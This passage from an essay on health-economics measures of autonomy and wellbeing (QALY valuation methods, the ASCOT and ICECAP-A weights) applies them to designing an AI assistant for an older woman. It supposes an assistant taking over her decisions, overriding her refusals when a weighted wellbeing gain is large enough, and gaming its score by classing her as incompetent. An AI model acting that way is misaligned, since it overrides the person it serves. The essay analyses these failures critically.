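With $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 2$, the utility is 0.67. The person insisted on an 80% chance of a cure partly because they dreaded losing the life they had, but the ordinary formula counts all of their reluctance to gamble as contentment with the headaches.

Loss aversion affects time trade-off in the same direction. Trading ten years in a health state for seven healthy years improves seven years and loses three. If losses count double, a person who is indifferent to the trade has $7(1-u) = 2 \times 3 \times u$, so $u$ is 7/13, or about 0.54.

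Probability weighting affects only the gamble. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If our respondent treats a 20% risk of death as though it were 25%, and an 80% chance of a cure as though it were 75%, the gamble gives

$$u = \frac{0.75}{0.75 + 2 \times 0.25} = 0.6$$

The two methods now give 0.60 and 0.54, instead of 0.8 and 0.7. They are closer together, and both are much lower. (For a very bad state, probability weighting can have the opposite effect. Someone who would accept a 10% chance of a cure may be overweighting that 10%, which makes the score too low.)

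### Correcting the answers

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tested whether these causes could explain the whole gap. They asked 99 students at the Rotterdam School of Management to imagine reaching 50 in perfect health and then catching a disease that would affect their remaining 20 years. The students valued the same health states by time trade-off and by standard gamble.

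The researchers also measured how each student felt about gaining and losing years of life, using a long series of choices between two medicines. From these choices, they estimated each student's loss aversion and individual curves for probability weighting and the value of time. Earlier studies had corrected for only some of these factors or assumed the curves followed a particular formula. The results cover 97 students, leaving out two for whom the experiment couldn't work because they refused to give up any years.

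The median student weighed losses twice as heavily as gains, and 72% were loss averse to some degree. Correcting for all three factors almost closed the gap:

| State | Trade-off, raw | Gamble, raw | Trade-off, corrected | Gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| 31221 | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| 32341 | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

The raw gaps range from 0.085 to 0.128 and are all statistically significant, while the corrected gaps are 0.04 or less and not significant. Taken alone, loss aversion had the biggest effect on time trade-off, lowering the mildest state's score from 0.665 to 0.537. For the gamble, loss aversion and probability weighting each lowered the same state's score from 0.75 to about 0.64.

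Correcting for the value of time lowered the time trade-off scores here, although it should raise them if later years are worth less, as in the 0.7 to 0.75 example. The students treated years given up as losses, and the first years lost hurt more than further ones. Giving up three years of ten therefore felt like more than three tenths of losing all ten, which made them reluctant to trade at all. Lipman and colleagues think their wording of the tasks probably contributed.

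This is good evidence that loss aversion and probability weighting cause much of the gap, but the near-perfect agreement is less certain. When the researchers fitted standard formulas to the same students' answers instead of using their measured curves, a gap of about 0.1 remained. The correction also assumes that people judge gains and losses against life with the illness. Some earlier research suggests that people facing a gamble may judge them against full health, in which case the equations don't apply.

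The corrected values are also very low. State 21211 means slight trouble walking, slight trouble with usual activities and no other problems. The Dutch value set gives it 0.876. The students' raw answers gave it 0.665, and the correction moved it further from the Dutch value, to 0.492. Even when a correction makes two methods agree, both could be wrong.

### First offers and long lives

The number of healthy years an interviewer first offers in a time trade-off, say five or nine, affects the result, though it shouldn't if the search continues until the respondent is indifferent. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Influenced from the start*, a survey of 1,249 members of a Norwegian web panel who each valued eight health states. In the main experiment, 484 of them compared ten healthy years followed by ten in a poor state with a shorter life entirely in full health. The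 researchers randomly assigned each of them one of eleven first offers, from 10 to 20 healthy years.

People who saw a higher first offer gave higher values. The average rose by 0.37 between the lowest and highest first offers, or by 0.19 after the researchers excluded people whose answers suggested they hadn't understood. Psychologists call this pull of a first number on later answers anchoring bias, which is unrelated to anchoring to death. Even the smaller shift exceeds every gap between gamble and time trade-off values in the Rotterdam experiment.

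The other 765 people used the procedure from the 1990s British survey. Some first compared ten years in the poor state with immediate death, as the original respondents had, and others first compared them with five healthy years. Starting with five healthy years raised the average by 0.40 across all respondents and by 0.09 after exclusions. The comparison with death may have affected people for reasons other than the number.

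Nobody knows what a respondent would have said without a first offer, so researchers can't remove the bias afterwards. They can vary the starting point at random so that one arbitrary number doesn't bias everyone's answers in the same direction, but the average may still be off. Interviewers might also reduce the bias by keeping people engaged, so the figures from Augestad and colleagues' online survey may overstate the problem in face-to-face studies.

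The starting point had little effect on the order of the states or the distances between them, which is encouraging for a designer who needs only an exchange rate between wellbeing and autonomy. If every value rises by 0.1, an extra year of life in a poor state becomes more valuable, but the benefit of moving from one state to another and the ratio of two such benefits stay the same.

The length of the imagined life also affects the answers. Besides the ten-year tasks, Matza and colleagues asked people how much longer they expected to live and repeated the questions with the closest of 20, 30, 40 or 50 years. They compared the two versions in 35 people who completed both in 2011 and in the 101 people in 2013. The longer life gave lower average utilities in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.09, and five of the differences were statistically significant. In 2013, for example, the time trade-off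 utility of moderate arthritis was 0.74 with ten years and 0.68 with the longer life. These results contradict constant proportional trade-off, the assumption that people would give up the same share of any lifespan.

Short time horizons can also hide preferences. In the 2011 interviews, 97.5% of people rated mild arthritis above moderate, but only 32.5% gave it a higher score in the ten-year trade-off. When the trade-off used the longer life, 54.3% did. The increase was smaller in 2013, from 51.5% to 62.4%, and could have been due to chance. It seems plausible that a 30-year-old asked to imagine dying at 40 thinks more about the early death than about the arthritis.

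### Mistakes and preferences

The Rotterdam students' corrected score of 0.492 implies that a year with slight problems is worth only about half a year in full health. But on average, the students were willing to give up only about a third of their remaining lives to be rid of the problems. An economist who uses the corrected score overrules that choice, on the grounds that it reflects the students' dread of losing years as well as their view of the problems.

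Whether something counts as a loss depends on how the choice is described. A person who expected seven healthy years would see ten years with headaches as a gain in time and a loss of health, and might choose differently from someone who expected ten years with headaches from the start. A health service shouldn't fund different treatments because an interviewer described the same two lives in a different order.

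But some people may care a lot about keeping the years they have. If they saw both descriptions and still refused the trade, correcting for their loss aversion would replace their judgement with an economist's theory. Lipman and colleagues call departures from the standard model "bias", but they don't claim that loss aversion is irrational. They aim to reconcile the two methods.

A useful test is whether people would stand by an answer once they knew what had influenced it. Few would defend a value that depended on the interviewer's first offer, but many might defend caring less about distant years. An agency that already discounts future health, as NICE does, would still have to avoid counting that preference twice.

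Excluding people is a cruder correction, and it can go wrong in the same way. Augestad and colleagues excluded anyone who valued all eight states the same, valued none above being dead, or scored the worst state above the best. These rules removed 33% of the people who began with immediate death but only 9% of those who began with five healthy years. The opening question was assigned at random, so it must have caused many of the answers that the rules treated as misunderstandings.

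### The value set that NICE turned down

The same dispute delayed England's move to the five-answer EQ-5D by years. Devlin and colleagues released their English value set in 2016, based on interviews with 996 people who each completed ten time trade-off tasks and seven discrete choice tasks. NICE and the health department then commissioned an independent audit, because changing the value set could affect hundreds of funding decisions.

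Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, reported that 47% of respondents valued more than a fifth of their states inconsistently, double the rate in the older British survey. The auditors called an answer inconsistent if it gave a state a value no higher than that of another state that was worse in at least one area and better in none. Over half of respondents said they had difficulty deciding when two lives were equally good, but these respondents gave fewer problematic answers, perhaps because they were the ones making an effort.

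The auditors also read the statistical code line by line. They concluded that the data could not determine unique values for the model's parameters, and that the computer had not reached a stable solution. The model treated a score of 1 as a cut-off, as though some respondents might have wanted to score a state above full health. According to the auditors, this made mild problems look less serious than they were.

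The value set's creators rejected these conclusions in their reply, *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (van Hout, Mulhern and Feng, 2020), calling many of the criticisms misleading or irrelevant and defending their model as appropriate for the data. NICE and the health department sought written opinions from four outside experts. *Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* (NICE, 2019), which sets out the questions for them, acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what counts as an inconsistent answer. Someone unsure whether a state is worth 0.70 or 0.75 may easily score a slightly worse state higher without having misunderstood anything.

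Fiebig (2019), one of the experts, looked for a middle ground in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* and noted that some of the criticisms were not specific to the English study. The audit's complaint that respondents had valued only 86 of the 3,125 possible states by time trade-off seems to be one of these, since the newer UK study covered only 102. The instability of the model is a more serious objection, because it casts doubt on the published numbers even if every respondent answered well.

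In October 2019 NICE announced that it would not use the English set, citing the audit and the experts' concerns about the data and the modelling. It kept the 1990s values and called for a new study with stricter checks. The interviews for that study took place between January and September 2023, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. An independent team checked the data at set points and checked the modelling for errors. Respondents could point out answers they would reconsider, and Rowen and colleagues excluded them. This lets respondents decide what counts as a mistake, but it can't catch a bias they don't notice.

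NICE adopted the new UK set in August 2026. Under the plan in its consultation document, NICE applies the new values to evaluations that begin after the change and doesn't reopen past decisions just to recalculate them. The worst state now scores −0.567, close to its value in the 1990s set, compared with −0.285 in the rejected English set. The new UK and English scores differ by 0.28 even though both studies used the same questionnaire and about a thousand people each.

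### Consistency looks like strength of feeling

Discrete choice experiments avoid the search for indifference, and with it the problem of the first offer. But they measure preferences only relative to how consistently people choose. With a term $s$ for the amount of randomness in people's choices, the logit formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)/s}}$$

If 73% of people choose A, then $(v_A - v_B)/s$ is 1. The difference in value could be 1 with $s = 1$, or 5 with $s = 5$, and the split in choices would be the same. Standard software sets $s$ to 1 and reports the result as if it were the difference in value.

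Ratios of weights are reliable only if $s$ is the same throughout, and *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* gives a reason to doubt that it is. People tend to agree about very bad and very good lives but disagree about the ones in between, so choices are probably noisier in the middle of the scale.

Offering death as one of the options creates another problem. In the same study, 282 people aged 65 and over were interviewed about 16 lives each. The ethics committee had concerns about asking people whether they would rather be dead, so interviewers asked whether a life that seemed worse than the respondent's own was still "a life worth living". Only 26% said no for any of the lives. At least 14% volunteered that life is always worth living, or something similar.

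For these people the chance of choosing life over death is exactly 1, and the logit formula reaches 1 only if the difference in value is infinite. The model still averages them with everyone else, so the position of death on the scale depends on their share of the sample. The researchers showed this by redrawing the sample in different proportions. The worst life scored 0.26 when 10% of respondents considered some lives not worth living, and −0.13 when 75% did. The relative weights of love, security, independence and the other features came from separate best-worst answers, which were the same each time.

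A person who would never choose death over a bad life might still give up two years out of ten to live the other eight in good health. The study therefore recommends choices in which length and quality of life both vary, so that such people can show what they would trade. *Drop Dead (2020)*, a research paper from OHE, goes further and argues that health values don't need to be anchored at dead. This is easiest to accept when a treatment leaves length of life unchanged, because in that case moving the zero point doesn't change the QALYs gained. When a treatment adds years, we still need a way to value an extra year in poor health.

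Reward models for AI systems use the same formula and have the same weakness. Suppose a company shows people pairs of responses from an assistant for older users. In some pairs, one response is better for the user's wellbeing, and 88% of people prefer it. In others, one response gives the user more control over daily life, by the same amount on a scale from 0 to 1, and 62% prefer it. The reward differences are 2 and 0.5, so the implied exchange rate between autonomy and wellbeing is one quarter. At that rate, the 82-year-old woman's assistant takes over, because its threshold for doing so is any rate below one third.

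Now suppose judgements about control are twice as noisy, because raters can't tell from a short exchange which decisions this user would want to make herself. The true difference is then 1, not 0.5, the rate is one half, and the assistant should leave the decisions to her. Even a million comparisons wouldn't correct the error, because they would give the same 62%.

Raters who never accept a response that overrides a user's refusal are like the people who never choose death. If 14% of raters do this, the model learns a somewhat larger penalty for overriding refusals, but a big enough gain in wellbeing can still outweigh it.

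A company could detect some of this by showing raters the same pairs twice. If raters often reverse their judgements about control but rarely those about wellbeing, the smaller reward for control partly reflects uncertainty, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much people care about control. If raters give the same answers both times but still disagree with each other, their preferences differ, and a single weight describes few of them.

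## How much weight do people give autonomy when they are asked?

Health economists have surveyed the public to estimate how much people value autonomy, though never with an AI assistant in mind. They use questionnaires that cover more than the EQ-5D, which has no question about who makes a person's decisions. These questionnaires define autonomy differently. ICECAP-A treats it as independence, while ASCOT and the EQ-HWB have questions about control over daily life. None of them covers freedom from interference, meaning that nobody overrides a person's choices.

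### Being able to be independent

ICECAP-A is a questionnaire for adults that draws on the work of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Sen argued that we should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, rather than by their income or happiness. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* (van Loon, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2017) gives one of his examples, in which a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

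ICECAP-A is the questionnaire that Flynn and colleagues valued in their best-worst survey, with its four levels each of stability (feeling settled and secure), attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Two of the five sets of values look like this:

| Level | Stability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (full) | 0.2221 | 0.1881 |
| 3 | 0.1915 | 0.1560 |
| 2 | 0.1013 | 0.0836 |
| 1 (none) | −0.0008 | 0.0063 |

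A person's score, from 0 to 1, is the sum of the five values that match their answers.

According to Flynn and colleagues, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment each account for around 18% of the scale, and stability and attachment for around 22% each. If the weights are instead based on the distance between the lowest and highest levels, which is the most a person could gain or lose, autonomy and stability stay the same, but attachment rises to 25% and achievement falls to 16%. An even split would give each of the five items 20%, so people treat autonomy as slightly less important than average.

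Going from no independence to level 2 adds 0.077, and the next step adds 0.072, but the last adds only 0.032. Someone who is completely independent therefore loses little by dropping one level, and more than twice as much by dropping a second. A weighted sum with a single weight on autonomy would not reflect this difference unless the designer built the same uneven steps into the autonomy score.

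Suppose an assistant takes over a man's bills, appointments and shopping. He feels much more secure, so his stability rises from level 2 to level 4, but his autonomy falls from level 4 to level 2. His score changes by

$$(0.2221 - 0.1013) + (0.0836 - 0.1881) = 0.1208 - 0.1045 = +0.016$$

On the average values, he is very slightly better off. But the average covers two groups of respondents that the statistical model identified, one of 216 people and one of 197. On the model's own scale, which has larger units, the first group's values give

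$$0.932 - 0.605 = +0.327$$

and the second group's give

$$1.144 - 1.208 = -0.064$$

The first group would clearly count the change as a gain. The second would count it as a small loss, but the standard error of that result is about 0.09 if the errors in the four estimates are independent, so it may be safer to say that these people are close to indifferent. Autonomy takes up 14% of the scale for the first group and 22% for the second, so the 18% in the published values doesn't describe either group.

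Knowing which group a user belongs to would help a designer. Married people were more likely to be in the first group, which put attachment first. People who lived alone or felt lonely were more likely to be in the second, which put stability first and autonomy a close second. The 82-year-old woman with the AI assistant lives alone, but this is only weak evidence that she would resist the trade, because marital status and household size no longer predicted the group once the researchers looked at all the background characteristics together. Loneliness still did, but the survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether the loneliness or the concern for independence came first.

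A bigger problem with applying these values to an assistant is that ICECAP-A measures autonomy as independence. Flynn and colleagues describe a wheelchair that does nothing for an older person's health but lets them get around without help, and ICECAP-A would record that benefit under autonomy. An assistant that let a woman manage without a home carer could also raise her autonomy score, even if it made most of her decisions. The autonomy term in the example would then have the wrong sign. ICECAP-O, the earlier questionnaire for people aged 65 and over, also measures independence and has the same problem.

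### Some control, but not enough

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), developed by researchers at the University of Kent, measures quality of life for people who need help with things like washing, meals or getting out. One of its eight areas is control over daily life, which an AI assistant would directly affect if it took over someone's decisions. Another is personal safety, the usual reason for taking over decisions.

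| Level | Control over daily life | UK | Japan | Personal safety | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As much as I want | 1 | 1 | As safe as I want | 0.880 | 0.717 |
| 2 | Adequate | 0.919 | 0.954 | Adequately safe, but not as safe as I would like | 0.452 | 0.385 |
| 3 | Some, but not enough | 0.541 | 0.089 | Less than adequately safe | 0.298 | 0.156 |
| 4 | None | 0 | 0 | Not at all safe | 0.114 | 0.089 |

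The weights come from *Development of Japanese utility weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* (Shiroiwa, Moriyama and colleagues, 2019), which reports them alongside the older UK weights. The wording is slightly shortened from ASCOT-Carer, a version for people who look after a relative or friend. The version for care users has the same four steps.

Shiroiwa and colleagues interviewed 1,050 people in five Japanese cities. Each person imagined needing care, read eight descriptions of such a life, and picked the best, worst, second-best and second-worst thing about each. They then valued eight more descriptions by time trade-off. In both countries, having as much control as one wants scores 1 on the scale and having none scores 0.

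Suppose an assistant takes over enough of a person's day that their control falls from level 1 to level 3 and their safety rises from level 3 to level 1. Under the UK weights, the loss of control subtracts 0.459 and the gain in safety adds 0.582, for a net gain of 0.123. Under the Japanese weights, the same changes subtract 0.911 and add 0.561, for a net loss of 0.350.

Researchers convert these sums into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) by multiplying them by 0.203 in the UK and 0.221 in Japan, figures that come from the time trade-off answers. The trade then adds 0.025 QALYs a year in the UK and subtracts 0.077 a year in Japan. Over ten years, that is a gain of 0.25 QALYs in the UK and a loss of 0.77 in Japan.

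People in the UK and Japan disagree only about having some control but not enough, which keeps 54% of the value of full control in the UK and 9% in Japan. If control falls only to "adequate" in exchange for the same improvement in safety, the gain is about 0.5 in both countries. If the person loses all control, the loss is a little over 0.4 in both. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Japanese people care far more about control.

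Shiroiwa and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect *pin pin korori*, a Japanese expression for the wish to live a long, active life and then die quickly. The gap may also come from translation. In the English phrase, the person has some control, and a Japanese respondent who read the translation as mainly describing a lack of control would rate it lower. Japan's third-level weights are lower than the UK's in all eight areas, including food and the cleanliness of one's home, which have little to do with autonomy, but the gap is widest for control. A survey of bilingual people, with half answering in each language, could help distinguish the two explanations.

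### The same trade in other countries

Researchers have also valued ASCOT-Carer in several countries, which allows a rough check. Nguyen, Jokimäki and colleagues surveyed 1,005 people in Finland (*Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, 2021). Trukeschitz, Hajji and colleagues surveyed 1,001 in Austria (*What's important when caring for a loved one?*, 2021). Shiroiwa, Nakamura-Thomas and colleagues surveyed 914 in Japan (*Japanese preference weights of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit for Carers*, 2022). Respondents imagined looking after someone, so "safety" includes the fear of abuse or injury from caring. To make the results comparable, the table divides each result by the distance between full control and none.

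| Survey | Value of "some, but not enough" control | Net effect of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| UK, care users | 0.54 | +0.12 |
| Finland, carers | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Austria, carers | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| Japan, carers | 0.17 | −0.22 |
| Japan, care users | 0.09 | −0.35 |

In Finland, the gain in safety and the loss of control cancel out almost exactly. The Austrian loss could be sampling error, and it is based on estimates from before the researchers corrected for the make-up of their sample. The trade is therefore nearly even in the three European surveys, and modest changes in the weights would reverse the answer. By these weights, a designer who chose wrongly in such a close case would do little harm on average. The loss is much larger in both Japanese surveys. The second Japanese study attributes its low third-level weights to the translation, to people's preferences, or to both.

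Van Loon and colleagues explain that the phrase "as I want" in the top level is meant to capture freedom of choice, while the lower levels describe more basic needs. But respondents put little value on moving from adequate control to as much control as they want. They valued this step at 0.081 in the UK and 0.046 in Japan, and in Finland and Austria its value was not statistically significant. The same step in safety was worth 0.428 in the UK and 0.332 in Japan.

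Part of the reason may be the wording. The second level of safety is described as being less safe than the person would like, whereas the second level of control is described as adequate. Respondents could reasonably read the first as a complaint and the second as satisfactory. An assistant that moved a user down one step in control and up one step in safety, from level 2 to level 1, would score +0.347 in the UK and +0.286 in Japan, but some of that apparent benefit could come from this difference in wording.

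People describing their own lives do seem to distinguish the top level of control from the level below it. Van Loon and colleagues cite a study in which those who chose "as I want" differed from those who chose "adequate" on a separate scale of control and autonomy. But the weights come from people who compared short descriptions of imaginary lives, and they may not have noticed the difference between the two levels.

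### A weight depends on what it is a weight against

Control has the widest range of any area in ASCOT in both the UK and Japan, at 17% and 16% of the whole scale respectively. An even split among the eight areas would give each 12.5%. Independence has a similar share of ICECAP-A, at 18%, but that is slightly below the 20% average for its five items.

This matters for the exchange rate between autonomy and wellbeing. The 82-year-old woman's assistant should take over only if the rate is below one third. Suppose a designer takes the UK weights for ASCOT, uses control as $A$, and lets $W$ cover the other seven areas, scored from 0 at their worst levels to 1 at their best. Their ranges add up to 4.76, so

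$$\frac{w_A}{w_W} = \frac{1}{4.76} \approx 0.21$$

and the assistant takes over. If the designer lets $W$ cover safety alone, which has a range of 0.766, the rate is 1/0.766, or about 1.3, and the assistant leaves the decisions to her. The answers come from the same survey, and neither involves a mistake. A gain of 0.10 across seven areas is simply a much bigger improvement than a gain of 0.10 in safety. The invented figures for the woman didn't specify which of these she would get, and without knowing that, a designer can't use either rate.

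The same calculation with ICECAP-A, setting autonomy against the other four items, gives a rate of 0.22 overall, and 0.16 and 0.28 for the two groups of respondents. All three rates are below one third, but they too hold only if the assistant improves everything else on the list by a tenth of the distance between the worst and best levels. Better protection against falls is unlikely to do that by itself.

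### Feeling out of control

The EQ Health and Wellbeing (EQ-HWB) is a newer questionnaire for comparing health treatments with social care and support for carers. It has 25 questions, and a short version has nine. Both versions still have experimental status, so the wording may change (Keetharuth, Mukuria and colleagues, 2025, *EQ Health and Wellbeing EQ-HWB*).

Its control question covers how often in the past week the person felt they "had no control over my day-to-day life". The questionnaire defines control as having the choice to do things, or to have them done for you, as and when you want. This definition suits an AI assistant well. A woman who happily leaves her shopping to the assistant and can change the order whenever she likes has lost no control under it, though she might score as less independent on ICECAP-A.

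An early draft of the short version asked about coping instead of control. Respondents in the pilot study *Applying EuroQol Portable Valuation Technology to the EQ* either treated coping as a judgment of the whole state or ignored the description and thought about how well they themselves would cope. The researchers replaced coping with control, which didn't cause these problems.

The most recent weights come from the choice experiment by Wang and colleagues. Half the respondents saw the health features first, and the other half saw the wellbeing features first.

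| How often the person feels they have no control | UK, health first | UK, wellbeing first | Australia, health first | Australia, wellbeing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only occasionally | +0.020 | −0.044 | +0.008 | −0.048 |
| Sometimes | −0.013 | −0.024 | −0.018 | −0.006 |
| Often | −0.011 | −0.032 | −0.028 | −0.039 |
| Most or all of the time | −0.060 | −0.069 | −0.065 | −0.079 |

Only the bottom row is statistically different from zero in all four groups. Some of the other figures make little sense, such as the Australian result in which feeling out of control occasionally is worse than feeling that way often. The deduction for constant loss of control is about half of what the same people gave moderate pain, and 15% to 20% of what they gave very severe pain.

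On the UK weights for ASCOT, losing all control lowers the score by 0.203, about three times as much as in Wang and colleagues' study. Differences in method may explain some of this, since the ASCOT scores rely on time trade-off and Wang and colleagues used choices between lives of different lengths. The other items in each measure probably matter too. ASCOT has no question about pain, mobility or mood, so respondents who read that someone has no control over their life may imagine a person who is ill or miserable, and rate the state lower for that as well. Wang and colleagues described pain, mobility and mood separately, so their respondents had less reason to infer them from a lack of control.

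They describe control as one of the lowest-ranked features in their survey, whereas studies of the nine-question version placed it between third and fifth. They think that adding physical features such as vision and hearing may have shifted attention towards health. But the change in rank is smaller than their description suggests. Ranked by the deduction for the worst level, control comes between sixth and ninth of their 13 features, and between fourth and seventh among the nine that the two versions share. Its deductions at several levels were also larger when the wellbeing features came first. A designer could therefore lower or raise the weight people give autonomy somewhat by choosing which other features to list and in what order.

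### A loss of freedom that the score missed

The Covid-19 restrictions let researchers see how one of these scores changes when a government limits what almost everyone may do. *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing* (Mitchell, Morton and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of the UK, Australia and the Netherlands in early 2021. Participants filled in ICECAP-A for the present, for the first lockdowns in April 2020, and for February 2020, before any restrictions.

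Average scores in the UK fell from 0.810 before the pandemic to 0.710 in the first lockdown, then recovered to 0.767 by February 2021. The falls were smaller in the other two countries. In the first lockdowns, all five capabilities declined in every country, with the largest drops in stability and enjoyment. By February 2021, autonomy had returned to its earlier level in all three countries, but the other four capabilities remained lower in the UK and Australia.

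The UK was then in its third national lockdown. It scored 88 out of 100 on an Oxford index of how strict government policies were, compared with 80 in April 2020, during the first lockdown. Yet on average, people rated their independence as highly as before the pandemic.

People may have got used to the rules or found ways to manage within them. They may also have taken the question to be about coping without help, which a ban on visiting friends hardly affects. Scores on the autonomy item did fall in April 2020, so it can detect some effects of a lockdown, but the survey can't show what changed afterwards. Participants also had to remember how they had felt up to a year earlier. Mitchell and colleagues note that their pre-pandemic averages match earlier surveys, which is reassuring about the total score but less so about a single item.

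The result would have mattered if a government had used the scores to set policy. Mitchell and colleagues valued a year of full capability at £33,500 and estimated that the UK was losing £6.4 billion of capability a month in February 2021. Hardly any of that sum was for lost autonomy. It did include losses of enjoyment and attachment, some of which the restrictions presumably caused, but the restrictions did not count as a loss in themselves if people still felt independent. An AI system that used ICECAP-A to score its own rules for users could likewise count the rules themselves as no loss if users still felt independent.

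### What respondents never had to consider

All of these scores are sums, so losing control lowers the score by the same amount whatever else is going on in a person's life. That is hard to believe, because losing control surely harms a woman less if her daughter visits every day and argues with the assistant on her behalf than if she has nobody. To allow for this, a model needs interactions, which are extra weights for particular combinations of features.

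ICECAP-A has ten pairs of features, and each pair needs nine extra weights, so a model with every two-way interaction would have 90 weights on top of the 15 for the features themselves. Flynn and colleagues couldn't estimate any of these interactions, because respondents in a best-worst survey of this kind never choose between whole lives. A conventional choice experiment could estimate them, but they judged that the necessary sample would be far too expensive. Wang and colleagues did ask people to choose between whole lives but also left interactions out, because there were too many combinations and they had no theory about which would matter. A survey about an assistant could test just one or two interactions, such as whether control matters more to people without close friends or family.

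Respondents also valued states of life without being told how those states came about. Two women might both say they have adequate control, although one asked her assistant to manage her money, tried it for a month and can take the job back whenever she likes, while the other discovered that her assistant had started doing it. ASCOT gives them the same score if their other answers match. The score also wouldn't change if an assistant had the power to overrule its user but hadn't yet had reason to, as long as she felt in control.

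Sen thought the process of choosing matters in itself, as well as the options a person ends up with. Van Loon and colleagues think ASCOT's control question and its "as I want" answers reflect this concern, but they question whether "as I want" makes people think about their freedom or just about whether they are content. Researchers could include the process in the descriptions by stating whether the person agreed to the arrangement and whether they can end it. They could then measure how much safety people would give up to keep the right to refuse, although someone who regards consent as a right may not accept that any amount of safety makes up for its absence.

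## Should autonomy be a weight, a limit or the goal itself?

A weighted sum can't represent the preferences of people who wouldn't give up the right to refuse for any amount of safety. The designer of the 82-year-old woman's assistant could instead limit how much autonomy the assistant may take from her while it pursues her wellbeing, or drop wellbeing from the objective and tell the assistant to increase her power over her own life. These approaches lead to different behaviour even when designers agree about how much autonomy matters.

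### Everything has a price

In the weighted sum from the earlier example,

$$V = w_W W + w_A A$$

$A$ is her control over daily life. The sum gives sensible results in ordinary cases. Most people are happy for their bank to block a suspicious payment, which takes away little control and may save them a lot of money, but would object if the bank started choosing what they buy. A single exchange rate can account for both reactions, and a designer can publish it for others to dispute.

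Treating autonomy as a weight causes trouble when the possible gain in wellbeing is large. If control counts half as much as wellbeing, an assistant that could raise her wellbeing from 0.4 to 0.9 by reducing her control from 0.9 to 0 would do so even if she refused, because the gain of 0.50 exceeds the weighted loss of 0.45. Her distress would matter only as a reduction in her wellbeing.

Weights can also be hard to spot. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a score for whole economies that regulators could use to limit automation. It multiplies agency, wellbeing and economic stability:

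$$\text{HUF} = A \times W \times E$$

Kandasamy writes that multiplying the three components allows "no cross-component compensation", but this is true only when one of them is zero. Otherwise, if agency halves and wellbeing doubles, the score stays the same. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\ln A + \ln W + \ln E$, in which each component has a weight of 1, so a 1% fall in agency is offset by about a 1% rise in wellbeing. That rate follows from using a plain product, and nobody asked people whether they would accept it.

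Agency here is also not what the word usually suggests. It combines the share of people in work, whether wages reach a living wage, and how much of the time freed by automation goes to family and rest instead of being lost. Nothing in it covers who makes a person's decisions. Wellbeing depends on hours of family time and rest, compared with 7 and 8 hours over a typical American's five working days:

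$$W = \left(\frac{\text{family hours}}{7}\right)^{0.5} \times \left(\frac{\text{rest hours}}{8}\right)^{0.5}$$

The two exponents are also weights. Kandasamy says they come from surveys of how people spend their time, but the paper sets both at 0.5 without deriving that figure.

The weights mattered in Kandasamy's simulation, in which three programs representing government, industry and the population learned by trial and error, with the score as their reward. Under settings based on the United States, agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75, while wellbeing rose from 1 to between 2.0 and 2.4. Stability barely changed, and the score rose to between 1.4 and 1.7. At the midpoints of these ranges, the score would still have risen if agency had counted twice as much as wellbeing, and would have fallen only if agency had counted more than about 2.6 times as much.

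Kandasamy considers this a bad outcome, in which people have more free time but wages too low to enjoy it, and recommends a separate legal minimum for the share of freed time that reaches workers. That seems right, but the formula for the minimum has a flaw. Kandasamy says the minimum doesn't depend on the wellbeing exponents, because $W$ is 1 without automation, but how fast $W$ rises from there does depend on them. With the American settings and freed time split evenly between family and rest, automation starts to improve the score when about 20% of freed time reaches workers if both exponents are 0.5, but only at about 33% if both are 0.25. A minimum calculated from the score depends on the score's weights, so a regulator who distrusts those weights needs another basis for setting it.

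### A floor under her control

A designer who wants a limit can tell the assistant to

$$\text{maximise } W \quad \text{subject to} \quad A \ge a$$

where $a$ is the lowest level of control it may leave her with. In the earlier example, her control was 0.90 when the assistant advised her and 0.60 when it took over, so with a floor of 0.7 it has to stick to advice, however much safer she would be if it took over.

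Medicine already combines a measure of benefit with a limit of this general kind. NICE uses QALYs to decide which treatments the health service offers, but in England an adult with the mental capacity to make the decision can refuse treatment for any reason, even if the refusal will be fatal. Suppose a blood transfusion would give a 40-year-old man another 30 years at a utility of 0.9, and he refuses it on religious grounds. He loses 27 QALYs, which at £25,000 each would justify spending £675,000 to save him. His doctors must still respect his decision, and they don't weigh his freedom of religion against the lost QALYs.

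A patient has the right to refuse treatment but can't insist on a drug that NICE has turned down. An AI company could divide decisions in the same way, using wellbeing scores to choose which features to build and recommend, and letting each user decide which ones to switch on.

The medical rule protects freedom from interference, whereas the floor protects a level of control over daily life, and each can fail where the other works. If a woman's assistant quietly takes over her bills, a rule about refusals wouldn't help her, because nobody gave her a chance to refuse. A floor would, but it would also stop her from handing over her bills, shopping and appointments if she wanted to. Medicine makes sure patients get the chance to refuse by requiring informed consent, which means doctors have to explain a treatment and ask before they go ahead, except in cases such as an emergency where the patient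 is unconscious.

The rule also depends on a judgement about capacity. When patients can't understand or weigh up the relevant information, others decide in their best interests. Under English law, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that a person lacks capacity, but it is tempting to treat it as proof. An assistant told to maximise a patient's wellbeing, except where she competently refuses, would get a higher score each time it classed her as incompetent, so someone else should judge her capacity.

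### What a limit costs

A limit might seem to avoid putting a price on autonomy, but it implies one. Suppose the assistant can choose any mix of wellbeing and control on the curve

$$W = 0.91 - \frac{A}{12} - \frac{A^2}{6}$$

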